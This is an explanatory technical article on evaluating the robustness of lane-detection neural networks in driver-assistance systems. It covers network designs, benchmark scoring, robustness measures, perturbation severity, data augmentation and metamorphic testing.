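# Testing lane-detection networks against augmentation, sensor noise and adversarial inputs as safety evidence

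## How lane detection steers a car

Lane detection finds lane markings in a camera image and works out where they lie on the road ahead. Carmakers build several driver-assistance functions on it. Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car drifts towards a line. Lane keeping assist briefly steers the car back, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of new US passenger vehicles with lane keeping assist rose from 1.4 percent in model year 2015 to 86.3 percent in model year 2023. The paper cites earlier studies that link the function to fewer lane-departure crashes. The benefit is uneven, though, because the camera has to see the markings, and worn paint, low contrast or bad weather can make them hard to see.

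Early detectors relied on hand-written rules for finding edges and bright stripes. Almost all detectors today are neural networks, functions with very many adjustable values, or parameters, which engineers set by training on labelled road images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, write such a detector as a function f with parameters θ that turns an image I into a set of lane positions. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the average loss over a dataset D, where the loss penalizes the gap between predicted and labelled positions. Training constrains the network only on images like those in D, so engineers have to test how it behaves on other images.

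### From the camera to the steering wheel

A camera behind the windscreen measures light through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel records only one colour. The image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and firmware that turn these raw readings into a colour image, estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It also corrects the white balance, suppresses noise and compresses the range of brightness so that a dark road and a bright sky are both visible in one image. Pre-processing software then crops and shrinks the image and rescales its pixel values to the range used in training. Each of these stages alters the image and can introduce errors.

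The network outputs lane lines, usually in image coordinates, but the car has to steer in metres. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning*, describe the usual remedy, inverse perspective mapping, which projects the lines from the image onto the ground. The geometry is short. Suppose the road is flat, the camera sits h metres above it and has a focal length of f pixels. A road point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead then appears fX/Z pixels sideways from the image centre (call this u) and fh/Z pixels below the horizon (call this v). Solving for the road position gives

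Z = fh/v and X = uh/v.

With h = 1.2 metres and f = 1,000 pixels, a marking 30 rows below the horizon is 40 metres away, and a sideways error of one pixel is 4 centimetres on the road. Near the car, 300 rows below the horizon, the same error is 4 millimetres. If the car's nose dips and the assumed horizon is five rows off, the calculated distance becomes 34 or 48 metres instead of 40. He et al. point out that on hills and rough roads the projection gives wrong lines even when the network has found the markings perfectly in the image, which is why some newer networks predict lines directly in three dimensions.

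The next stage is the lane tracker, software that picks out the two lines bounding the car's own lane and follows them from frame to frame. A simple tracker keeps a running estimate of each line and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement. If that fraction is 0.2, a line that jumps sideways by a metre for a single frame shifts the estimate by 20 centimetres, and later frames pull it back. If the jump lasts ten frames, which is half a second at 20 frames per second, the estimate moves by 1 − 0.8¹⁰ of a metre, or 89 centimetres. Trackers in real cars are more elaborate, but they also face the trade-off that heavier smoothing reduces the effect of brief errors and slows the response to real bends.

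*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) combines published lane-detection networks with the steering code of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In this set-up, a model predictive controller (MPC) steers the car along the midline between the left and right lane lines. The MPC uses a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where different sequences of steering commands would take the car over the next few seconds. It selects the sequence with the lowest total penalty, typically for distance from the path and abrupt steering, carries out only the first command, and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. At 30 metres per second and 20 frames per second, the car travels 1.5 metres between frames. Each steering command changes where the camera will be for the next image, so an error in one frame can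 alter the frames that follow.

### How a network represents a lane

A lane-detection network outputs numbers, and software reconstructs the lane lines from them. What the numbers represent strongly affects the mistakes that occur. Surveys classify the designs differently, and Zhang and colleagues count five families.

Segmentation networks classify every pixel as lane marking or background. SCNN, a widely used example, gives each line in the image its own class. The method can follow a marking of any shape, but most of its computation goes to background pixels, and *PoseDriver* (2026) reports that SCNN runs at only 7.5 frames per second. Nothing forces the labelled pixels to form a line, so the labelled area can break up where a lorry or glare hides the paint. The post-processing that turns pixels into curves may then drop a fragment or join pieces of two different lines.

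Row-wise networks choose, for each of a fixed set of image rows, the one horizontal position most likely to hold a given line, which is a much smaller task than segmentation. Sato and Chen quote more than 300 frames per second for one such network, UltraFast, at an accuracy close to that of segmentation. The method assumes that a line crosses each row once, which is false for a marking that runs almost horizontally through the image, as on a sharp bend. *CLRerNet* (2023) describes a later version of UltraFast that adds positions by column to handle such lines. Another typical error is a line that jumps sideways from one row to the next.

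Anchor-based networks start from many straight candidate lines at preset positions and angles. They score each candidate and predict sideways offsets that bend the best ones onto the lane markings. Because the candidates are long and straight, the method suits motorways, but it may also mistake other long straight features of the road surface for markings. Sato and Chen suspected that LaneATT, the only anchor-based network they tested, had this weakness, but they could not separate the effect of its design from that of its training images.

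Keypoint networks find individual points on the markings, then group them into lines. The network in *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (2022) predicts the offset from each point to the start of its line, and groups points that lead to the same start. The grouping can be wrong even when every point is accurate. One marking may then split into two lines, or a line may cross from one marking to another where they run close together. *GFSR* (2026) identifies the dependence on grouping and post-processing as the lasting weakness of keypoint networks.

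Curve-fitting networks predict the coefficients of a curve. *PolyLaneNet* (2020) fits one polynomial to each marking and runs at 115 frames per second. In a cubic, x = a + by + cy² + dy³, the effect of an error in d grows with the cube of y, so a small error can produce a smooth, plausible line that is in the wrong place where y is large. *DALNet* (2023) attributes the lower scores of these networks to the difficulty of learning such abstract coefficients. Sato and Chen add that the networks lean towards straight lines because most lines in the training data are straight, a bias that can help on a straight motorway.

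### The TuSimple scores

Researchers compare these networks mostly on public datasets, and one of the most influential comes from a 2017 competition run by TuSimple, a self-driving truck company. The dataset holds 6,408 motorway images of 1280 by 720 pixels, taken in stable light, and 2,782 of them are for testing. The labels give the horizontal position of every lane line at rows 10 pixels apart.

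Sato and Chen set out the scoring rule. Let H be the set of sampled rows. For a predicted line and the true line it belongs to, tpᵢ is 1 if the two lie within 20 pixels of each other at row i, and 0 otherwise. Then

accuracy = Σ tpᵢ / |H|,

the share of rows on which the prediction is close enough. A predicted line counts as correct, a true positive, if its accuracy is at least 0.85. With 50 sampled rows, a line that is close enough on 43 of them passes (0.86) and a line that manages 42 does not (0.84).

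The F1 score works on whole lines. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are correct, recall is the share of true lines that the network found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an image has four true lines and the network predicts five, of which three pass, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. On CULane, another large benchmark, a predicted line passes if a strip drawn along it overlaps enough with a strip drawn along the true line.

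Published accuracies on TuSimple are high: 96.53 percent for SCNN, 95.87 for UltraFast, 95.63 for LaneATT and 88.62 for PolyLaneNet. These scores count pixels in single frames and treat every line alike, so a high score does not by itself mean that a car would stay in its lane.

### openpilot and the systems now on the road

Many of the driving experiments in this field use openpilot, software that controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. It runs on a device with cameras that comma.ai sells for owners to fit to their existing cars. Because the code is public, researchers can run it in simulation, alter it and connect their own networks to it, which they cannot do with a carmaker's system.

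Sato and Chen used openpilot 0.7.0, whose network fitted curves to the lane lines. The version matters because comma.ai has since abandoned that design. According to its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the series current in late 2026, in 2021 the company began shipping models trained end to end, which learn to produce a driving path from the camera images without reference to lane lines. In 2025 it also replaced the hand-coded MPC with planning learned using a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change as the car acts. Version 0.11 still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on the screen.

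Experiments on the older versions therefore show how a design with explicit lane lines behaves, but their numbers do not carry over to the current product. A misleading road can still mislead the current version, because it also derives its path from camera images. However, it does not steer by lane lines, so a tester must judge the path or the car's movement instead. Safety concerns remain with the new design. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles had killed three people.

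It is less clear how carmakers' own systems use lane detection. Lane keeping assist acts when the car nears a line, so it needs an explicit estimate of where the line is, and the adoption figures above suggest that most new US cars have this feature. More advanced systems are moving to online map construction. A lane detector typically takes one forward image, while online map construction combines images from all around the car into an overhead map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*). The paper lists Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted it. Such a map still represents lane lines explicitly, and it can misplace or omit them just as a lane detector can.

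Public sources support no firm estimate of how many production cars steer end to end and how many use explicit lane lines. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the end-to-end approach, cautions that companies working on driverless cars may use such components without publishing their designs. Explicit lane lines are no longer the only way to steer a car from camera images, but they are still common enough for their errors to matter.

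### Missed, false and displaced lines

The midline rule determines how an error in a detected line affects steering. When a car is centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, the true lines lie 1.8 metres to its left and right. If the network displaces one line by 30 centimetres, the midline moves by 15 centimetres. If it displaces both lines by 30 centimetres in the same direction, the midline moves by 30 centimetres, but equal displacements in opposite directions cancel. A displacement that grows with distance ahead of the car resembles a bend, so the controller steers into a curve that does not exist.

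The harm a false line does depends on where it lies. A false line two lanes away has no effect. A sealed crack one metre inside the left marking, at −0.8 metres, moves the midline half a metre to the right if the tracker accepts it as the lane's edge. Mistaking one real line for another is worse. Sato and Chen describe a system that takes the far line of the left-hand lane for the left line of its own lane. That line lies at −5.4 metres, so the midline falls at (−5.4 + 1.8)/2 = −1.8 metres, and the car steers toward a path along the true left marking. Lane keeping assist does not follow a midline, but a false line can make it correct the steering when the car was not leaving its lane.

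When the network misses a line, the software can detect the gap in its output. The tracker can briefly reuse its last estimate, or the controller can plan a path half a lane's width from the remaining line. When both lines are gone, the system has to hand steering back to the driver. False and displaced lines are harder to catch because they look like ordinary output, so they may not trigger a handover.

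Even the handover after a missed line is not fully dependable. Yang and colleagues studied 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers, comparing the lane status on the dashboard with the driver's steering and with the confidence of an independent vision system observing the same road. They estimated that the dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47 percent of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive, and that in half of the low-confidence episodes it never did. When the dashboard showed "detected" but the independent system's confidence was low and the driver was not in control, the car's sideways position varied about 60 percent more over the next three seconds than when the dashboard and the independent system agreed.

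The 47 percent is an estimate because nobody outside the manufacturers can observe these detectors' output. It comes from a statistical model that assumes all three signals can be wrong and that their errors are independent. That second assumption fails if the car's own camera and the independent one tend to misjudge the same stretches of road. The episode count does not depend on the model, but it does treat the independent system's low confidence as the sign of trouble.

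### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is an abnormal condition in a component that can cause it to fail, such as a memory cell in the ISP that is stuck at one value. An *error* is a difference between a computed value and the correct one, such as a lane line half a metre from the marking. A *failure* is the loss of an intended behaviour, such as keeping the car in its lane. A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither is certain. The ISP may never use the stuck cell, and the tracker may smooth away a displaced line before the steering reacts.

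An error can also arise when every component works as specified, for example when the network classifies a tyre mark as a lane line. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the system's performance or specification is inadequate for the situation on the road.

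The demands on a lane-centring system depend on its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic for which its makers designed it. If the ODD excludes snow, the system does not have to find markings under snow, but its makers must make sure that it stops steering, or that the driver takes over, when snow begins to cover the markings. Inside the ODD, engineers use hazard analysis and numerical safety requirements to determine how large an error in a lane line the car can tolerate and for how long.

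## What it means for a lane detector to be robust

Engineers call a lane detector robust if its lines stay close enough to the correct ones when something disturbs the image. To turn this into a test, they have to specify a network f, a set of scenes, a family of perturbations with a severity for each, a distance d between predicted and correct lanes, and a tolerance ε. A perturbation t changes an image x into t(x). If y stands for the correct lanes in the changed image, the error is

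e(x, t) = d(f(t(x)), y),

and the output is acceptable if e(x, t) ≤ ε.

With the camera from the earlier example, TuSimple's 20-pixel tolerance corresponds to 80 centimetres on the road 40 metres away, but only 8 centimetres at 4 metres. A better distance measure for steering is the largest sideways error, in metres on the ground, along the two lines that bound the car's lane. A missing line has no position, so the tester must assign it an error, such as half a lane's width. Any value above ε gives the same pass-or-fail count, but the choice affects the average error.

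### Average, probability and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated average-case from worst-case robustness for networks that classify images. Applied to lanes, the average-case version is

average error = E[e(x, t)],

where E is the mean over scenes and perturbations, weighted by how often each occurs on the road.

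The second version is the probability of staying within tolerance, P(e(x, t) ≤ ε). Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, first defines it for a single image, as the share of random perturbations up to a given size that leave the output unchanged, and then averages over all images the network may receive. A classifier's answers are either right or wrong, so its average error gives the same information as its probability of a correct answer. This is not true of a lane detector, because its errors vary in size. With a tolerance of 30 centimetres, errors of 31 centimetres and 3 metres each count as one failure, but the larger error adds almost ten times as much to the average.

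The worst-case version takes the largest error over a bounded set B of perturbations:

worst error = max e(x, t) over all t in B.

The set of changes B might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness steps. This version doesn't require knowing how often each change occurs, but finding the maximum over B takes an adversarial search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the probability version between the other two, because it requires a correct output under most perturbations but not all.

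An invented example shows how far the three can differ. Suppose B contains 100 perturbed copies of one scene, all equally likely. Network A is wrong by 5 centimetres on 94 of them and by 2 metres on the other six. Network B is wrong by 25 centimetres on 98 and by 40 centimetres on the other two.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 16.7 cm | 25.3 cm |
| Share within 30 cm | 94% | 98% |
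| Share within 20 cm | 94% | 0% |
| Worst error | 200 cm | 40 cm |

Network A has a lower average error, but Network B has a lower worst-case error. B is more likely to stay within a tolerance of 30 centimetres and A within 20, so a tolerance picked for convenience can decide the ranking. Zhao also lists measures of the tail, such as the mean of the worst few percent of errors. Over the worst five copies, that mean is 200 centimetres for A and 31 for B. If the car can drive safely with a steady error of 25 centimetres, B is probably the safer network, since an error of 2 metres is more than half a lane. Whether it can depends on the vehicle and can't be determined from image tests.

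Testing cannot fully establish any of these quantities. The average and the probability both depend on how often each perturbation occurs, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the common case in which nobody knows that distribution. Even when the distribution is known, a finite sample cannot verify the probability itself, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, and supports only a statement made at some level of confidence. If 1,000 independent random perturbations of an image produce no failure, the failure probability for that image is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A search for the worst case that finds no failure may have missed one.

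### Accuracy lost and accuracy kept

Reports of robustness tests often give the drop in accuracy, which can mislead. If perturbations lower one network's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent and another's from 75 to 70, the second network's drop is only a third as large, but it is 10 points less accurate on the perturbed images.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven networks on simulated roads with environmental illusions such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks. SCNN lost the least accuracy, falling from 69.36 to 65.31 percent. GANet, a keypoint network, lost the most, falling from 88.08 to 80.55 percent, but it was still about 15 points more accurate than SCNN on the disturbed roads.

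Hendrycks and Dietterich met the same problem with image classifiers. They divided each network's total error on corrupted images by that of AlexNet, an early network, and multiplied by 100. On this scale the newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, a clear improvement on AlexNet's 100. When they subtracted each network's error on clean images before dividing, so that only the deterioration counted, the improvement disappeared. Newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images. The drop in accuracy helps with diagnosis because it shows how much of the error the perturbation causes. The remaining accuracy matters more for safety, and a tester should report both.

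A related mistake is to compare the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean image instead of with the correct lanes. This comparison needs no labels, so engineers can run it on unlimited road footage, and it can reveal instability. But it cannot show that the lines are right, because a network that places a line on the same kerb in both images would pass the comparison despite being wrong both times.

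### Sorting perturbations

Perturbations differ in their cause, in whether they change the correct answer, and in whether someone chose them. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts causes by four stages in an image's path: the environment; the sensor and optics; the image signal processor (ISP), together with rendering and compression; and data transfer through the rest of the system. It records the visible effect separately, under headings such as noise, blur, colour and occlusion, and combines cause and effect into twelve groups.

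Blur shows why the separation is useful. An out-of-focus lens, movement during the exposure and excessive smoothing in the ISP can all blur an image, but in different ways. On a straight road, the car's forward motion smears the image along lines that radiate from the vanishing point. Lane markings lie along these lines, so motion blur may fill the gaps in a dashed marking while leaving its sides fairly sharp. Defocus softens the sides as well. A network that passes a test with one kind of blur may therefore fail with another.

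Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy has limits, since many real perturbations have mixed causes and assigning them to a group is partly a matter of convention. The taxonomy also covers only damage to the image. Environmental illusions need a separate category, because the shadow of a guard rail can look like a lane marking even in a technically flawless image.

Which labels a tester can use depends on whether the perturbation changes the correct answer. Noise doesn't move the lanes, so the output should stay the same (invariance). If the whole image shifts sideways, the predicted lines should shift with it (equivariance). If a tester shifts an image by 25 pixels but keeps the old labels, a network that follows the shift perfectly will fall outside the 20-pixel tolerance on every row. Becker and colleagues warn of this error in object-detection benchmarks that warp the image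 but leave the annotations unchanged. A third group of perturbations, which includes dense fog and deep snow, removes the evidence for any answer.

The table applies the three distinctions to some typical cases.

| Perturbation | Where it arises | Correct lanes in the image | Chosen to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at night | Sensor | Unchanged | No |
| Camera knocked out of line | Sensor and optics | Shifted with the image | No |
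| Wrong white balance | ISP | Unchanged | No |
| Part of a frame lost | Data transfer | Unchanged where the road is visible | No |
| Fog that hides the markings | Environment | None visible | No |
| Shadow of a guard rail | Environment | Unchanged | No |
| Pattern on the road, found by optimisation | Environment | Unchanged | Yes |

The last column affects the choice of measure. Corruptions and environmental illusions occur with some frequency, even if nobody has measured it, so an average or a probability makes sense for them. An attacker picks whatever works, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, arguing that for reliability it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. This division is sensible but not strict, because a strip of tape on the road might be litter or an attack, and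 the network makes the same error either way. Where the frequency is unknown and the possible harm is severe, a safety engineer may also want to know the worst case.

### How severe a test should be

Most benchmarks grade perturbations from 1 to 5, following Hendrycks and Dietterich. These levels are only labels for software settings. Becker and colleagues compared two programs' "Gaussian blur" on the same photographs using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as pixels move further from their original values. Level 1 in one program gave 27.5 decibels, about the same as level 3 in the other (27.4 decibels). In one set of elastic distortions, level 3 even changed the image much less than level 2. A claim that a network "passes level 3" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the program and the measured strength.

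The upper limit needs a better justification than the end of a software scale, such as a physical measurement. In fog, contrast falls with distance Z roughly as e^(−βZ), where β is the attenuation per metre, and meteorological visibility is about 3/β. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, simulates fog for lidar, a laser range sensor, by setting a physical parameter to 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these values are read as attenuation per metre, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres. A lane marking 40 metres ahead would keep 82 percent of its contrast in the lightest fog and 9 percent in the densest. For camera images, the benchmark instead uses a software library's preset fog levels 1, 3 and 5, which do not appear in weather records.

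Engineers can also set the limit by how often conditions occur within the ODD. They might test up to the fog density that conditions exceed in only 0.1 percent of driving time. The limit should vary by region because weather does. Shen, Hu and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, suggest giving heavy snow more weight for systems that operate in the Arctic. The weakness of this approach is that rare conditions still occur. A fleet that drives a million hours a year would spend 1,000 of them beyond the 0.1 percent limit, and the system needs a safe response for those hours too.

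The third possibility is to ask what people can still see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the network's either. They measure severity as visual change,

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives. Δᵥ is 0 if people cannot notice the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

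To find the limits, they showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked whether there was a car in them. The limit for each type of change is the Δᵥ at which people's accuracy drops significantly. The limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for defocus blur, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. A network passes if its accuracy on images altered up to that limit is at least as high as on the originals. None of the 13 networks passed with 95 percent confidence, although some came close. For example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.53 to 99.08 percent under Gaussian noise.

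This rule compares a network's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals, so an inaccurate network can pass, as it can under any measure of lost accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, a network passes because it recognises one car in three both in the original photographs and after changes in brightness. A usable requirement would also set a minimum accuracy.

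*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 people and 14 corruptions, over the whole range of Δᵥ. No network matched human accuracy over the full range, but under Gaussian noise the best three of 21 were more accurate than people once Δᵥ exceeded 0.85, so the limit of human vision is not a limit for networks. The results are also a reason not to use one kind of noise to represent all of them, because four kinds affected people about equally, while most networks were more robust to uniform than to Gaussian noise.

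Neither experiment involved lanes, and the numbers should not carry over to lane detection. Recognising a car at a glance is a different task from placing a line to within a few centimetres, and a driver watches the road continuously. In a lane experiment, people would mark the lines in perturbed road images to find the severity at which their marks drift out of tolerance. Visual change would be better measured by the contrast of the markings than by VIF, which assesses the whole image. Lane markings fill a small part of the image, so erasing them would barely raise Δᵥ even though it makes the task impossible.

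### When the right answer is "no lane found"

If fog hides the markings completely, the right output is "no lane found", and the definition of robustness has to allow for it. Labels from a clear photograph of the same place would still give the correct lane positions, but the foggy image doesn't show them, so any line the network draws is a guess.

The tester adds an empty answer ∅ to the possible values of y and sets y = ∅ when no marking is visible. For those images, an empty output has zero error and any line is a false detection. When markings are visible, an empty output is a miss. The two kinds of failure need separate counts because a network can eliminate either one trivially. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show no markings. A network that never outputs a line makes no false detections but misses the lanes in 900 images, while one that always outputs lines misses none but makes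 false detections in the other 100.

Ordinary benchmark scores can reward guessing when markings are hidden. If a tester adds artificial fog to an image and keeps the original labels, a network that draws lines where lanes usually lie will match some labels by luck and score higher than one that correctly outputs nothing. Relabelling the foggy images removes this advantage, but someone has to decide which markings remain visible. The human criterion helps with that decision even if its published numbers do not transfer. A tester could accept either a line within tolerance or an empty output at severities between the point where people stop placing the lines reliably and the point where they can no longer see them.

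Fog usually hides distant lane markings before near ones. With a visibility of 50 metres, a marking 10 metres away keeps 55 percent of its contrast and one at 40 metres keeps 9 percent. The detector's best output may therefore be a line that ends where the marking is no longer visible. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 10 metres in a third of a second, so the controller must also receive the length of the visible line and treat a very short one as a reason to slow down or hand over control.

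An empty output is also ambiguous, since the road may have no markings or the image may be too poor to show them. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that an absence of detections does not imply that an object detector is perceiving reliably. They add a small network that takes the detector's internal features as input and calculates how far an image lies from the average of clean training images. An image beyond a set threshold counts as degraded, regardless of what the detector finds in it. Engineers choose the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean images, and may have to recalibrate it for a new camera. For lane detection, such a monitor could distinguish an unmarked road from a fogged lens. It would not detect worn paint on a clear day, because the image itself is not degraded.

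*SnowyLane* (2025) describes detecting lanes on snow-covered rural roads from roadside infrastructure instead of painted lines. For a network with that task, "no lane found" would be wrong as long as the roadside features are visible, even if snow covers every marking. The specification therefore has to define whether the network must detect painted markings or the lane itself, because the correct output for the same image depends on it.

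## Data augmentation as training and as test

Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of images, is used both to train lane detectors and to test them. In training, it adds variety that the original photographs lack. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (2022), which presents the later version of UltraFast (UFLDv2), reports that with only resizing and cropping, the network reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on its training images but did poorly on the test set. The remedy was to shift each training image and its lane labels by a random amount, so that lanes appeared in more positions.

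Augmentation can also prepare a network for a particular camera. In *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025) adapted networks to a camera on the car door, pointed at the wheels. They warped 2,200 CULane images and their labels to the new viewpoint, used a generative model to fill in the road hidden by the original car's bonnet, and pasted in the body of their own car. On 1,081 real images from the door camera, the F1 score of SCNN rose from 0.27 to 0.69 and that of UFLDv2 from almost zero to 0.65, although ordinary cropped images alone had already brought UFLDv2 to 0.49. All the test images came from one daytime drive, but none were made with the software that produced the training images.

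That separation matters because the two uses of augmentation conflict. If engineers train a network on images with Gaussian noise and then test it with the same noise, a good score shows that the network has learned to cope with that noise. This is useful if such noise occurs on the road, but it is not evidence about rain on the lens or any other perturbation. Very little exposure during training is enough to spoil the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained image classifiers on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

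### Invariance and equivariance

Two equations express what a network f should do with an augmented image. If a change t leaves the lanes in place, as a moderate change in brightness does, invariance requires

f(t(x)) = f(x).

If t is a shift, rotation or flip, equivariance requires

f(t(x)) = T(f(x)),

where T moves the lane positions in the same way that t moves the pixels.

A rotation by an angle φ about the image centre takes a point at (u, v), measured from the centre, to

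(u cos φ − v sin φ, u sin φ + v cos φ).

Rotating an image by 5 degrees moves a point 300 pixels below the centre 26 pixels sideways, which is more than TuSimple's tolerance of 20. Because TuSimple stores each line as one position per fixed row, rotating the labels means recalculating where each line crosses those rows. Shifts and rotations also leave blank areas at the edges. UFLDv2's training procedure extends the labels to the image boundary, but in a test it is safer not to score rows where the altered image shows no road.

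Even if a network is equivariant, the correct steering response depends on why the image shifted. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a sideways shift of 25 pixels looks like a turn of 1.4 degrees. If the car has turned, the lane has moved relative to it and the controller should steer back. If a knock has turned only the camera, a perfectly equivariant network will place the lane a metre off at a distance of 40 metres, unless the software corrects the camera calibration. The tester has to decide which event the shifted image represents.

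### The horizontal flip

A horizontal flip of an image W pixels wide moves column u to column W − 1 − u. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) flips half of the frames from a car's central camera and reverses the sign of the steering angle for each flipped frame. It does not flip frames from the side cameras, because flipping turns a left view into a right view and makes the steering correction for that camera wrong.

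When a training image is flipped horizontally, the names of the lane lines must change as well as their positions. Suppose the left line of the car's lane crosses some row of a 1,280-pixel-wide image at column 400 and the right line crosses it at 900. After the flip they are at 879 and 379, so the old left line is now the right one. If the software numbers K lines from left to right, line k becomes line K + 1 − k. Without this step, SCNN, which has a separate class for each line, would get contradictory training labels. A test of the midline would not reveal the mistake, since the midline is at column 629 whichever line is called left, but a lane departure warning would warn about the wrong side.

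Even with correct labels, a flipped image may show a road that does not exist. Traffic that kept right now keeps left, and writing on signs runs backwards. On US motorways the left edge line is yellow and the right one white, so flipping swaps the colours. *Visual Chirality* (2020) defines this kind of asymmetry as the error that comes from assuming that images and their mirror images follow the same statistics. *End-to-end Learning of Image based Lane-Change Decision* (2017) notes that with rear-view cameras the centre line always appears in the left view, and one of its set-ups uses a separately trained network for each side.

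Some researchers flip images to simulate driving on the other side of the road, as *VPGNet* (2017) does for lane detection. The evidence that flipping can replace local data is weak. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict steering angles from US images and tested them on Australian highways. For PilotNet, the mean squared error was 344 after training on the original images and 930 after training on flipped ones. Further training on Australian images cut these errors to 4.17 and 3.51 respectively, so flipping helped a little when combined with local images.

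The figure of 930 needs caution because the paper describes flipping the images but does not mention reversing the steering angles. Without that reversal, a network would learn to steer the wrong way, which would fit the negative correlation (−0.47) between its predictions and the true angles. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses no images and instead mirrors the map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left, for a driving policy trained in Boston. The gain is modest, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to differences such as junction layout and lane width.

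Whether a failure on a flipped image matters therefore depends on the ODD. If the car will drive only in the United States, a yellow line on the wrong side is outside the ODD, so the failure does not breach a safety requirement. If the manufacturer also sells the car in Australia, the flipped images may reveal that the network depends on the side of the road, but the evidence for that market has to come from Australian roads.

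### Finding errors without new labels

Metamorphic testing uses invariance and equivariance to find a network's errors on unlabelled images. The idea comes from software testing, where a tester may not know the right output for an input but does know how two outputs should relate. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that computes sines, which should satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester can check this without a table of correct values. In driving, the tester runs the network on a source image, alters the image, runs the network again and compares the outputs.

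The metamorphic relation has to suit both the change to the image and the output being tested. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, uses one relation for added weather and camera effects, where the detections should stay the same, and another for edits that move a light or change its state, where the detections should change to match. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a relation that expects the output to stay within an error margin when the lane narrows. This is reasonable for a steering angle but would be wrong for lane lines, because each line has to move 30 centimetres inwards when a lane shrinks from 3.6 to 3 metres around the same centre.

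Two outputs will rarely agree exactly, so the test needs a margin. *DeepTest* (2017) lets the steering angle vary within the network's error range on the original images, which reduces false alarms but gives an inaccurate network an easier test. For lane lines, a margin follows from the tolerance ε. Let r be the distance between f(t(x)) and T(f(x)). If T preserves distances, as a flip does, then

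r ≤ error on x + error on t(x).

With a tolerance of 30 centimetres, a disagreement of more than 60 centimetres proves that at least one of the two outputs is out of tolerance, but not which one. A smaller disagreement does not prove that either is out of tolerance, because both could be within it on opposite sides of the true line. *MarMot* (2023) points out that even full agreement does not prove that the lines are right. Metamorphic testing is therefore most useful for picking out suspicious images for people to label.

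### A benchmark of 32 perturbations

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) is the broadest comparison of perturbations for driver assistance. The team's literature search returned 2,943 papers and led to 20 sources and a catalogue of 38 perturbations in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, affine transformations such as shifts and rotations, graphic patterns, colour changes, and images altered by generative models.

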